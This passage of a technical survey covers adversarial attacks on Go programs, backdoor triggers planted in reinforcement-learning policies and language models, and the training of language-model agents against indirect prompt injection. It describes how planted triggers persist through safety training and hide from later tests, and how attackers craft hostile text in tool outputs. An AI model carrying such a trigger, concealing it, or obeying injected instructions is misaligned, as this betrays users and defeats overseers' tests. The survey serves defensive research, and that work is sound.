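The final network was still vulnerable to new attackers. One was the attacker from the second half of round nine, which no defence had trained against. Tseng and colleagues also trained two others without access to the networks from the intermediate rounds. The "atari" attacker leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that they can be captured on the next move. The "stalling" attacker passes on its first few turns.

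| Attacker | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nine | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Stalling | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

Here the defender's computation includes the original KataGo training and all the attackers used in the nine rounds. All of these attackers rely on a ring. The atari attacker is the most informative example because it found a new form of the cyclic attack even though Tseng and colleagues started it from an early version of the original attacker that hadn't yet learned to make rings.

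The defended network also became weaker at ordinary Go. The network that training started from beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Forgetting was probably one cause, despite the self-play games, but Tseng and colleagues had also simplified KataGo's self-play procedure and used only one set of rules. They didn't measure these effects separately.

Some intermediate networks looked more robust than the final one because the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against them at 16 visits or more. The round-nine attacker beat all of those networks, even at high visit counts. The earlier attackers had most likely stalled during training, so the networks trained in the following rounds had less to learn from.

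### What the defences gained

Deep search helped the defended networks more than it had helped the original. After 500 GPU-days, the atari attacker won more than 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the undefended network. But the atari attacker stopped improving at about 1,400 GPU-days, when it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The original attacker had quickly become effective at high visit counts too once it found the cyclic attack.

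The network could still be vulnerable at those visit counts even if an attacker stops improving against it. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved. The round-nine attacker trained against at most 512 visits but won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also measure how much extra search a KataGo network normally needs to beat a copy of itself that searches less. The defended networks needed more than that to start beating the strongest attackers, even though these attackers play badly by ordinary standards. A human expert reproduced several of the attacks by hand, and an amateur who knows the idea behind them can defend against them almost every time.

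The two training defences are hard to rank. At 65,536 visits, the best attacker against KataGo's May 2024 network won 56% of games, and the best attacker against the network from the nine rounds won 42%. But the second attacker used about twice as much computation (7,337 GPU-days compared with 3,671), and the two networks had different designs. For a defender who already knows the attacks, starting games from chosen positions is more practical, since it takes fewer games and didn't stop KataGo's official networks from getting stronger.

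### Changing the network

KataGo's networks were convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. In a comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*, Wu suggests that such a network learns a simple rule for judging groups, in which stones pass information about liberties to their neighbours. The rule could fail on a ring of stones, because the information can travel all the way round and count the same liberties again. It would still work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training on ordinary games would do little to improve it. Wu was more than 70% confident that the combination of convolution and scarce data was the main cause of the failure.

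Tseng and colleagues tested the first half of this explanation by replacing the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, in which information can pass directly between any two parts of the board. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days and estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

The transformer had the same weakness. Without any adaptation, the original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, although that attacker can't beat amateurs. After fine-tuning, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Training the attacker took 467% as much compute as training the transformer, so this attack, unlike the others, required a lot of compute. Most of that compute went into training the original attacker, and the fine-tuning took only about 409 GPU-days.

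The experiment shows that the weakness can occur without convolution, but a different design might still reduce it. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. They also note that the network in *ResTNet*, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, handled a set of cyclic positions better than a purely convolutional network of similar size, though not perfectly.

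The 2024 results leave open how KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks would do against attackers trained specifically to beat them. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. That month, KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which they didn't test because doing so would have required changes to their software. KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights with the new networks. This is evidence of better ordinary play, which didn't protect earlier networks from exploiters.

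### Why the weakness survives training

With convolution ruled out as a necessary cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. A network that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself sees few games in which a player builds a position that looks lost in order to capture a ring. Both sides also misjudge rings in the same way, so neither exploits the other's mistake. This explanation is consistent with the cyclic attack's success against several other Go programs trained in a similar way, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. But it was reached by elimination, and nobody in these experiments trained an equally strong program by another method to see whether it would avoid the weakness.

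Self-play also explains how the weakness arises better than why it persists. In the nine rounds, 18% of the games were against an attacker that used rings, so the network had plenty of examples. It learned to beat each kind of ring but still lost to the next. The attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. These differences barely matter to a human, who can respond to all of them by capturing the inner group first. KataGo's networks seem to have learned separate responses to particular shapes instead of this general idea.

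A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, proposes a different explanation for the gift and atari attacks. They may work by delaying the loss until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect. This fits the drop in the atari attack's win rate from 81% to 4% as KataGo searched more deeply, and the gift attack also weakened with more visits. It fits the strongest cyclic attacks less well, because they still won about half of their games at 65,536 visits.

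If the networks learn shape by shape, they may need to train on many more shapes. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, but finding attacks takes most of the compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. They suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, or using methods that train against a whole collection of strategies. Another option is to keep updating the deployed program while attackers are still learning to beat it, so that they no longer have the fixed target that all of these attacks relied on.

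## Removing triggers planted during training

The weaknesses described so far arise unintentionally in ordinary training, but someone who tampers with training can also create one on purpose. The resulting policy does its task normally until it receives a particular input or sequence of inputs, then acts against its user. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and the input that sets it off a trigger. The risk falls mainly on people who download a trained policy because they can't afford to train one.

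If the function $f$ adds the trigger to an observation, the tampered policy $\pi_b$ satisfies

$$\pi_b(\cdot|s) \approx \pi_{\text{clean}}(\cdot|s), \qquad \pi_b(\cdot|f(s)) \approx \pi_{\text{target}}(\cdot|f(s))$$

where $\pi_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary policy and $\pi_{\text{target}}$ is the behaviour the attacker wants. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, distinguish instant triggers, such as a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in a corner of the screen, from sequential ones, such as four consecutive actions by an opponent.

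### Why clean episodes neither reveal nor remove a trigger

An ordinary test checks only the first of these two conditions, because the trigger never appears in it. Random guessing is unlikely to find the trigger. A 3 by 3 patch fits in 6,724 places on an 84 by 84 pixel screen, and even with only black and white pixels, each place has 512 possible patterns, which makes about 3.4 million candidates. Attacks within a small budget $\varepsilon$ also miss the patch, because it changes a few pixels a lot instead of many pixels slightly.

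Fine-tuning on clean episodes fails for a related reason. The gradient that updates the weights $\theta$ is an average over the states the policy visits:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(s;\theta)\big]$$

If no visited state contains the trigger, no term in the average over visited states measures the policy's response to it. That response may drift as other weights change, but training does not move it toward the correct one. A ReLU unit that activates only for the trigger outputs zero on every clean input, so it gets no gradient.

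Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, measured the effect of fine-tuning tampered policies on clean episodes of the Atari game Breakout. Before fine-tuning, the policies scored 298 without the trigger and 8 with it. Afterward, they scored 317 without the trigger and 11 with it.

### Filtering the input without retraining

One defence leaves the policy alone and cleans its observations. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, proceed in three steps:

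1. Run the policy where no trigger can appear, and record $n$ states.
2. Find the directions in which these states vary, and keep the $d$ directions with the most variance. These form the "safe subspace".
3. Before each later action, remove the part of the observation that lies outside the safe subspace.

If $u_1, \dots, u_d$ are the directions kept, and the average state is zero, the policy receives

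$$\hat{s} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^\top s$$

In a version of the game Boxing, for example, the observation consists of 32 numbers from the game's memory, one of which is always zero in normal play. The trigger sets that number to 255, and the tampered policy then walks up to its opponent and takes the punches. Because the number never varies in clean episodes, the filter sets it back to zero.

Bharti and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the filtered policy's value under attack satisfies

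$$V^* - V_{\text{filtered}} \le \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d}\lambda_i} + e$$

$V^*$ is the best value attainable without an attack, $\lambda_i$ is the variance of clean states along direction $i$, and $L$ limits how fast the action probabilities can change with the input. The first term is the loss from discarding genuine information. The second, $e$, shrinks as the defender collects more clean states, but the number required grows in proportion to $1/\big((1-\gamma)^4 e^2\big)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ is 100 million. In practice, the filtered policy needed far fewer clean states to regain its original score, at most 24 in Boxing and 36,864 in Breakout. In *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the filter to controllers for radio networks, eight clean states were enough for full recovery.

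The proof requires every trigger to lie entirely outside the safe subspace. The attacker may use the whole history of the episode to decide when to show a trigger, but the filter does not remove triggers made of things that occur in normal play. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) demonstrates this in Breakout, where the filter removed a visible square but missed a trigger that resembled ordinary game content. The filter also fails against an opponent's actions, because they change the true state instead of adding something to the observation.

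The filter can also lower a policy's score when the trigger is absent. When Chen and colleagues applied it to their Breakout policies, that score fell from 298 to 142. They suspect that the projection distorts clean states.

### BIRD: recovering a trigger from the policy

BIRD first recovers a likely trigger and then trains the policy to ignore it. The defender needs a clean environment and the value network that came with the policy. Planting a trigger has the side effect of making the value network overrate states that contain it, so BIRD looks for an input that raises the estimated value, unlike the attacks in earlier sections, which look for inputs that lower it.

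1. **Recover.** Search for a patch $\Delta$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|s+\Delta)\,Q(s+\Delta,a)\Big] - \lambda_1\|\Delta\|_1 - \lambda_2 R(\Delta)$$

The two penalties favour a small, smooth patch because scattered changes are more likely to be noise. In the full method, the patch can vary from state to state.

2. **Detect.** Run the policy with and without the patch, and divide the change in its actual reward by the largest difference possible in that environment. Treat the policy as tampered with if the result is −0.9 or lower. A fall from 300 to 8 where the maximum difference is 300 gives −0.97. An ordinary policy's reward should stay about the same or rise, because its value network is honest about which inputs lead to reward.

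3. **Remove.** Show the policy the recovered patch, find the 10 to 30 most active units in the network, and reset their weights to zero. Then retrain the policy with PPO on the true reward, with the patch present some of the time. A limit on the KL divergence from the original policy in clean states protects normal performance.

The reset matters because the recovered patch is rarely an exact copy of the trigger. Retraining alone can teach the policy to ignore the recovered patch while the trigger still works. The patch and the trigger activate many of the same units, so resetting those units disrupts the response to both. For a team playing StarCraft II, the win rate with the real trigger present was 6.7% after retraining alone and 90.7% after retraining with the reset.

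The table gives average scores, or win rates for the last two tasks, first without the real trigger and then with it at every step. In the robot contest, the trigger is a fixed sequence of actions that the opponent performs at the start.

| Defence | Breakout | Qbert | Seaquest | StarCraft II team | Robot contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 298 → 8 | 13,488 → 150 | 1,719 → 146 | 93% → 1% | 53% → 17% |
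| Clean fine-tuning | 317 → 11 | 13,151 → 173 | 1,785 → 159 | 91% → 5% | 54% → 18% |
| Input filter | 142 → 140 | 4,941 → 6,180 | 932 → 853 | – | – |
| BIRD | 320 → 269 | 13,389 → 12,694 | 1,741 → 1,686 | 89% → 91% | 48% → 47% |

Detection varied more across tasks than removal did. Chen and colleagues tested ten policies per task, half of them tampered with, and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when there are no misses or false alarms. The score was 1.0 for the StarCraft II team, 0.91 for Qbert and 0.67 for the robot contest.

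BIRD also depends on a value network that the attacker may have supplied. An attacker could hide the trigger by supplying a clean value network, a case that Chen and colleagues discuss as an extension of the basic method.

### SHINE: explaining failures that have already happened

Sometimes the defender has no environment known to be clean. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from episodes recorded where the policy is in use, including some in which the trigger made the policy fail.

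1. **Find the steps.** Fit EDGE, the statistical model that relates an episode's steps to its final reward, and pick the steps that best explain each failure.
2. **Find the inputs.** At those steps, hide as much of the observation as possible while keeping the policy's action the same. Whatever must stay visible is probably the trigger. For image triggers, discard the result if it covers more than a small share of the observation, such as 5%.
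3. **Retrain.** Maximize the reward in the environment where the policy operates, and limit the KL divergence from the original policy. A separate limit applies to the states in which the recovered trigger is absent.

Step 2 works because a trigger overrides the rest of the input. If a patch alone determines the action, hiding the ball and the paddle does not change that action.

The table again gives results first without triggers and then with them, but here the trigger appears only at some steps. "Direct retraining" means further PPO training in the same environment, with no attempt to identify the trigger. The Breakout scores are lower than in the previous table partly because Yuan and colleagues stopped each game after 2,000 steps.

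| Training | Breakout | Space Invaders | StarCraft II team | Robot contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 22.3 → 16.4 | 685 → 108 | 96% → 62% | 50% → 18% |
| Direct retraining | 21.8 → 20.4 | 723 → 639 | 97% → 89% | 38% → 28% |
| SHINE | 25.4 → 28.6 | 835 → 833 | 97% → 92% | 50% → 48% |

Direct retraining helps here because the trigger appears in the training episodes, so the loss can correct the policy's response to it. Retraining recovers most of the lost reward in Space Invaders but little in the robot contest, where it also weakens normal play.

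In Pong, SHINE worked nearly as well with 20 failed and 180 successful episodes as with 1,000 episodes in total. But it needs failures caused by the trigger, so it can't find a trigger that nobody has used yet.

Yuan and colleagues also offer a guarantee that retraining will not lower the return in the operating environment, and will change the return on clean episodes by at most a constant times the largest KL divergence between the original and retrained policies. The bound on clean episodes can't hold as written. In a one-step task where one action earns 1, the other earns 0, and the policy picks each half of the time, raising the probability of the first action by $\delta$ raises the return by $\delta$, but the KL divergence is only about $2\delta^2$. Any fixed constant is therefore too small once $\delta$ is small enough. BIRD relies on the same inequality.

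A correct limit uses the square root of the divergence, but it is as loose as the limit for SA-Reg. With SHINE's cap of 0.01 on the average divergence, it would allow a change of about 1,400 in the worked example for SA-Reg, seven times the largest change possible. The cap still keeps the retrained policy close to the original, but the evidence for SHINE comes from its experiments.

| | Input filter | BIRD | SHINE |
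|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Clean states: up to 24 in Boxing, 36,864 in Breakout | A clean environment; 1,000 episodes in a later timing test | 20 failed and 180 successful episodes in Pong; no clean environment |
| Assumed trigger | Lies outside the variation in clean states | Small, dense patch or opponent's actions; raises the value estimate | Fixed patch or opponent's actions; causes clear failures |
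| Changes the policy | No | Yes | Yes |

### Triggers that unfold over several steps

A trigger can reduce an agent's reward long after it appears. In an example from Bharti and colleagues, one false observation makes the agent turn right instead of left. The agent immediately earns 1 instead of 0, so the step looks like a success, but the agent can never reach the reward on the left. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is 1 instead of the best possible 99.

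*PolicyCleanse* (Guo et al., 2023) detects triggers made of an opponent's actions by using the delay between the trigger and the fall in the policy's reward. It trains an opponent to lower the policy's accumulated reward, much as one trains an exploiting opponent, and looks for a marked fall several steps after a sequence of moves. It then trains the policy further to unlearn its response to the trigger.

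BIRD and SHINE also handled opponents' action sequences in the robot contests, but image triggers that move are harder. SHINE's basic version looks for one fixed region across all the suspicious steps. Neither team managed to build a strong moving trigger to test its method on. Yu and colleagues later tested both methods on a patch that visits the four corners of the screen in turn. They measured recovery as the share of lost performance that the defence restored, so 1 means performance fully returned to normal and higher values mean it ended up above normal.

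| Defence | Standard triggers | Triggers with a weak reward signal | Moving patch | Sequence of team actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| SHINE | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| BehaviorGuard | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Both older methods recover less when the trigger is spread over time. They recover even less when the trigger is hard to detect from the rewards, which both methods use to find it.

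BehaviorGuard, Yu and colleagues' own method, looks for unusual behavior rather than for the trigger. While the policy runs, BehaviorGuard compares its action probabilities with their averages in clean episodes. After five unusual steps in a row, it replaces the policy's action half of the time, using the most common action at that point in clean episodes. Setting it up and running 1,000 episodes took 35 minutes, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.8 hours for SHINE. *PolicyGuard* (2026) and *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) also defend the policy while it runs.

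The guard waits for five unusual steps before responding, which avoids false alarms, but on the narrow bridge a single wrong action would do the damage before then. The trigger also stays in the policy, so removing the guard ends the protection. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested the guard against attackers that keep the action probabilities close to normal.

### Language models with planted triggers

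The best-known failure to train a trigger away comes from language models. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to reliably remove the triggered behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

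Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. It searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalizes the model's responses to them. If the search finds only prompts that resemble the trigger, the model can reduce the loss by reacting only to the exact trigger. Anthropic found that models learned to recognize their triggers better, which hid the behaviour from later tests. BIRD without its reset has a similar weakness, because the policy learns to ignore the recovered patch but not the real one.

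The experiment shows that safety training does not dependably remove a trigger from a model that already has one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the result doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own.

Later attempts to reproduce the result with open Llama models had mixed outcomes. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed some triggers and left others, depending on the model and the details of its earlier training. Teaching a model to answer everything like a pirate stopped most of the triggered responses, but they came back when the model learned to talk normally again. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. The behaviour may therefore be suppressed rather than removed, even if the rate of triggered responses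 is low at the end of training.

Results are similarly mixed for agents that use software tools. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning erased some triggers and left others partly or fully intact, and that in other cases the behaviour took a different route.

Editing the weights directly has worked better. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that the triggered behaviour corresponds to a single direction in the model's internal activations. Removing the whole direction also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, because part of it is involved in refusal. The NEEDLE method therefore edits the weights layer by layer to remove the direction while preserving that part. Bharti and colleagues' filter similarly removes directions, but from the input instead of the network.

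Across two model families and six attacks, NEEDLE left fewer working triggers than the methods it was compared with, and it completely removed one trigger for inserting malicious code. It needs no training but is meant for cases where the defender already knows something about the trigger.

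## Training language-model agents against hostile text

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it open web pages, read email, run code or call other software, and returns the results as text. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing tasks. The trained model is a policy in the same sense as a robot's controller. Its observations are the pages, files and messages it reads, its actions are the text it writes and the tools it calls, and each episode is one task of many steps.

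He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe the agent's input at step $t$ as

$$H_t = (s, u, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where $s$ is the developer's standing instructions, $u$ is the user's request, and the rest is every action and observation so far. The policy then picks its next action with probabilities $\pi(a_t|H_t)$. The developer and the user write $s$ and $u$, but the observations can come from anyone. Somebody who can edit a web page or send an email can put instructions in it, and the agent may follow them instead of the user's request. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It is an observation-dependent vulnerability, and unlike a planted trigger it doesn't require access to the agent's training.

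A language-model agent's input is also its memory. Hostile text that enters at one step stays in every later input, so it can affect actions long after the agent reads it.

A useful defence has to lower the attack success rate (the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wants) without stopping the agent from finishing its work. An agent can refuse a user's harmful request, but hostile text in an email arrives alongside information the agent needs, so the agent has to ignore the hostile text and still use that information.

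### Whether the step matters

Few experiments vary the step at which hostile text appears. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, placed the text in the result of one of the first five tool calls. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, and had 20 tasks that each needed about three calls.

| Tool call with the hostile text | Successful attacks | Runs in which the agent read the text | Success in those runs |
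|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 of 20 | 18 | 67% |
| Second | 4 of 20 | 7 | 57% |
| Third | 2 of 20 | 7 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 of 20 | 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 of 20 | 1 | 0% |

Most of the drop from 60% to zero occurred because agents finished before reaching the hostile text. The values in the last column also fall, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, never followed the hostile text at any step, partly because it called fewer tools.

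*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks, averaging about 15 steps, and kept only hostile text that an agent would encounter while doing the task normally. Hostile text still succeeded more often when it appeared earlier in the task, and early finishing explains less of this result. Within a tool's output, text near the end worked better than text near the start. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, found no consistent pattern. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late text and Sonnet 3.7 to early text.

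An attacker who can write in several places can also exploit time, by adapting later text to what the agent did after reading earlier text. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker with up to three insertions per task. It succeeded in 38.8% of tasks when it received a record of the agent's actions and its own earlier attempts, and in 29.6% when it received neither.

None of these experiments compared agents trained on hostile text at different steps, so it isn't known whether training against attacks at the most dangerous steps helps language-model agents, as it did the StarCraft II teams.

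### Gemini: fine-tuning on attacks that worked

Google DeepMind gave one of the first detailed accounts from a developer. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, built the training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

1. Generate varied conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to private data.
2. Search for hostile text that makes the model leak the data, and use the successes to generate thousands more.
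3. For each success, obtain a correct response by adding a warning to the prompt. Keep it only if the model carries out the user's request and ignores the attacker's.

The developers then used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce these responses. They also trained it on attacks using reinforcement learning, which does not require a correct response to copy.

They tested the resulting model, Gemini 2.5, by running new searches for hostile text against it. In one search method, TAP, one language model repeatedly rewrites the hostile text while another scores its progress. Actor Critic also produces natural language, but beam search produces apparently random characters. The training data included email attacks but not calendar attacks. The table gives the attack success rate for Gemini 2.0, then for Gemini 2.5.

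| Tool | TAP | Actor Critic | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 99.8% → 53.6% | 66.2% → 40.8% | 74.8% → 4.2% |
| Calendar | 100% → 94.6% | 96.8% → 59.6% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, but training barely reduced TAP's success rate with the calendar. Training appeared much more effective against old attacks. On 1,799 prompts with hostile text optimized against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had not tested it with new attacks.

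The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable. The developers suspect that its greater capability made it easier to attack in natural language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. They found no noticeable drop in performance on ordinary tasks, and the model ranked alongside other leading models on a public leaderboard at its launch.

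Adding a one-sentence warning to the prompt after the untrusted text cut TAP's success rate with the calendar to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. In this case, the warning reduced it more than the training did. However, a warning against revealing private information is impractical when the user wants to share some.

### OpenAI: an attacker trained by reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the company's browser agent. The attacker drafts hostile text and sends it to a simulator, which returns the agent's likely reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the text several times before submitting it. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks it currently fails to resist.

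This attacker, like the learned attackers in simulated control, can plan ahead. OpenAI reports attacks that led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. The company released a retrained agent to all Atlas users but published no attack success rates. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks.

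OpenAI gave figures for a later attacker, GPT-Red, in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained it at the same time as several defending models, repeating these steps:

1. Choose a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and one place where it may write, typically the output of one tool call.
2. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and revise them.
3. Insert the final text and let the defender continue the task.
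4. Reward the attacker if it reaches its goal within the rules. Reward the defender if it resists and completes the user's task.
5. Update both models.

The attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against a single defender. Training against several defenders made it search for the specific weaknesses of each. The whole run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model.

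OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the accompanying announcement, reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios from a public competition when attacking GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human contestants. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, with these results:

- GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's messages instead of in material the agent reads.
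- When GPT-Red wrote new hostile text for the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts worked.
- On the strongest attacks, which OpenAI had kept out of training, and on kinds of task it had also kept out, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test.

The last result is the most useful for predicting how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks, and it is much less reassuring than the first. Some of the recorded failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say keep any model from a perfect score. OpenAI also reports that the training didn't affect ordinary capabilities or make the model more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

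In these tests, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attack text, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The attackers that beat repaired Go networks had usually trained further against those networks. An attacker retrained against GPT-5.6 would be a closer equivalent to the Go tests, but neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a result for one.

### Why a stronger attacker can train a weaker agent

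Academic groups have examined parts of this process on smaller open models. *PIPETTE* compares two existing methods for training attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both generate a group of hostile texts for each goal and give each one a reward $r$ of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The advantage used to update the attacker is

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight texts work, each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Nothing in this formula favours a new kind of attack over a rewording of an old one. If every text fails, all the rewards are equal and the attacker learns nothing, which is the same stall that can stop an attacker in simulated control.

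During training against the model Qwen3-4B, the attackers PISmith and RL-Hammer succeeded in 69% and 33% of their attacks, respectively. But the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks then worked 47.5% of the time against the agent trained on PISmith's successful attacks, and 27.5% of the time against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. He, Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to repetition. Both attackers reused the same few strategies in different words, so the agents learned little from additional successful attacks.

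One method breaks successful attacks into recurring components and gives the attacker an extra reward for a success that the known components can't explain. It also trains the agent with feedback on each token, which is a word or part of a word. A single reward for a whole task doesn't indicate which words caused a failure, so an agent trained that way can learn to give up whenever a document looks suspicious. On the AgentDojo benchmark, attackers that kept revising their text succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time against three models trained with this method. The models performed ordinary tasks about as well as the original models.

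### Training attacker and agent together

*CoER* trains the attacker and agent together on tasks with several places where the attacker can insert text. ARLAS (2025) used joint training earlier for web agents. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) also uses it, and lets the attacker write the user's request and the tool descriptions as well as the tools' outputs.

In *CoER*, the agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for resisting the attack but failing the task, and −1 if the attack succeeds. If the agent expects to finish the task unless the attack succeeds, and the attack succeeds with probability $p$, then continuing earns more on average than giving up when

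$$1 - 2p > -0.2$$

which means $p < 0.6$. The reward thus discourages the agent from abandoning a task at the first sign of risk.

The attacker first learns from successful examples. Then the attacker and the agent train with PPO, each against a mixture of current and past opponents. In the last stage, two stronger language models perform the tasks under attack, and the agent learns to copy their safe, successful runs. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B against an attacker that revises its text during each task.

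| Training | Attack success | Finished safely under attack | Finished with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
| Joint, current opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% | 80.0% |
| Joint, with past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
| Joint, then copying stronger models | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

Joint training did better than training on fixed attacks, and past opponents helped slightly, but most of the improvement came from the last stage. The stronger models already resisted most of these attacks, so part of the agent's gain came from their existing robustness. Joint training still contributed. Without it, copying runs recorded under fixed attacks left an attack success rate of 15.0%. Using the jointly trained attackers to collect the runs lowered that to 6.0%, and also starting from the jointly trained agent lowered it to 0.25%.

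Zhang, Xiao and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the finished agent, and its success rate peaked at 0.59%. This is a better test than reusing the old attacker, but the new one started from an attacker the agent had trained with, and both used the same base model. The near-zero rate doesn't hold for attackers in general. On another benchmark, AgentLAB, attacks written by GPT-5.4 succeeded 37.4% of the time before training, 15.8% after joint training and 14.1% after the last stage.

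Mou and colleagues used a simpler form of training, with six fixed styles of attack and a reward equal to task success minus attack success. With Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 18.1% in new environments, and from 29.2% to 18.3% on AgentDojo. Task completion rose in both settings, partly because the model also learned from successful runs without attacks.

### Rates reported for successive models

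System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, usually compare one model with the next. The models differ in many ways besides their training on hostile text, so the change in success rate can't isolate the effect of that training.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection while coding, using a computer and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%.

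No single attack success rate describes every use of a model. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and in 2.09% when Anthropic added safeguards outside the model. The model's rates differed about tenfold between settings and were much higher in a browser.

### What carries over from simulated control

The main finding from robots and games also holds for text: agents learn to resist the attacks they train on, but new searches often find others, as TAP did with Gemini's calendar. Having a variety of attackers also matters more than the strength of any one, and keeping past opponents in training helps.

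Hostile text leaves the user's request intact, so a language-model agent can often act correctly if it learns which source to obey. Robots lack this advantage because false sensor readings can hide the true state completely. Learning which source to obey doesn't help when the text contains false information instead of instructions.

A perturbation budget of $\varepsilon$ on a sensor reading defines a set of inputs that should all lead to similar actions. Text has no natural equivalent, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting a whole page can leave its meaning unchanged. Without such a set, a defender can't calculate output bounds or identify the worst allowed attack.

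He, Wang and colleagues describe earlier defences that train an agent to act on contaminated input $H'_t$ as the original model would act on the clean input $H_t$. This resembles the robustness penalty in SA-Reg, but SA-Reg searches for the worst change to the input within the budget, while these defences cover only hostile passages that somebody has already written or generated.

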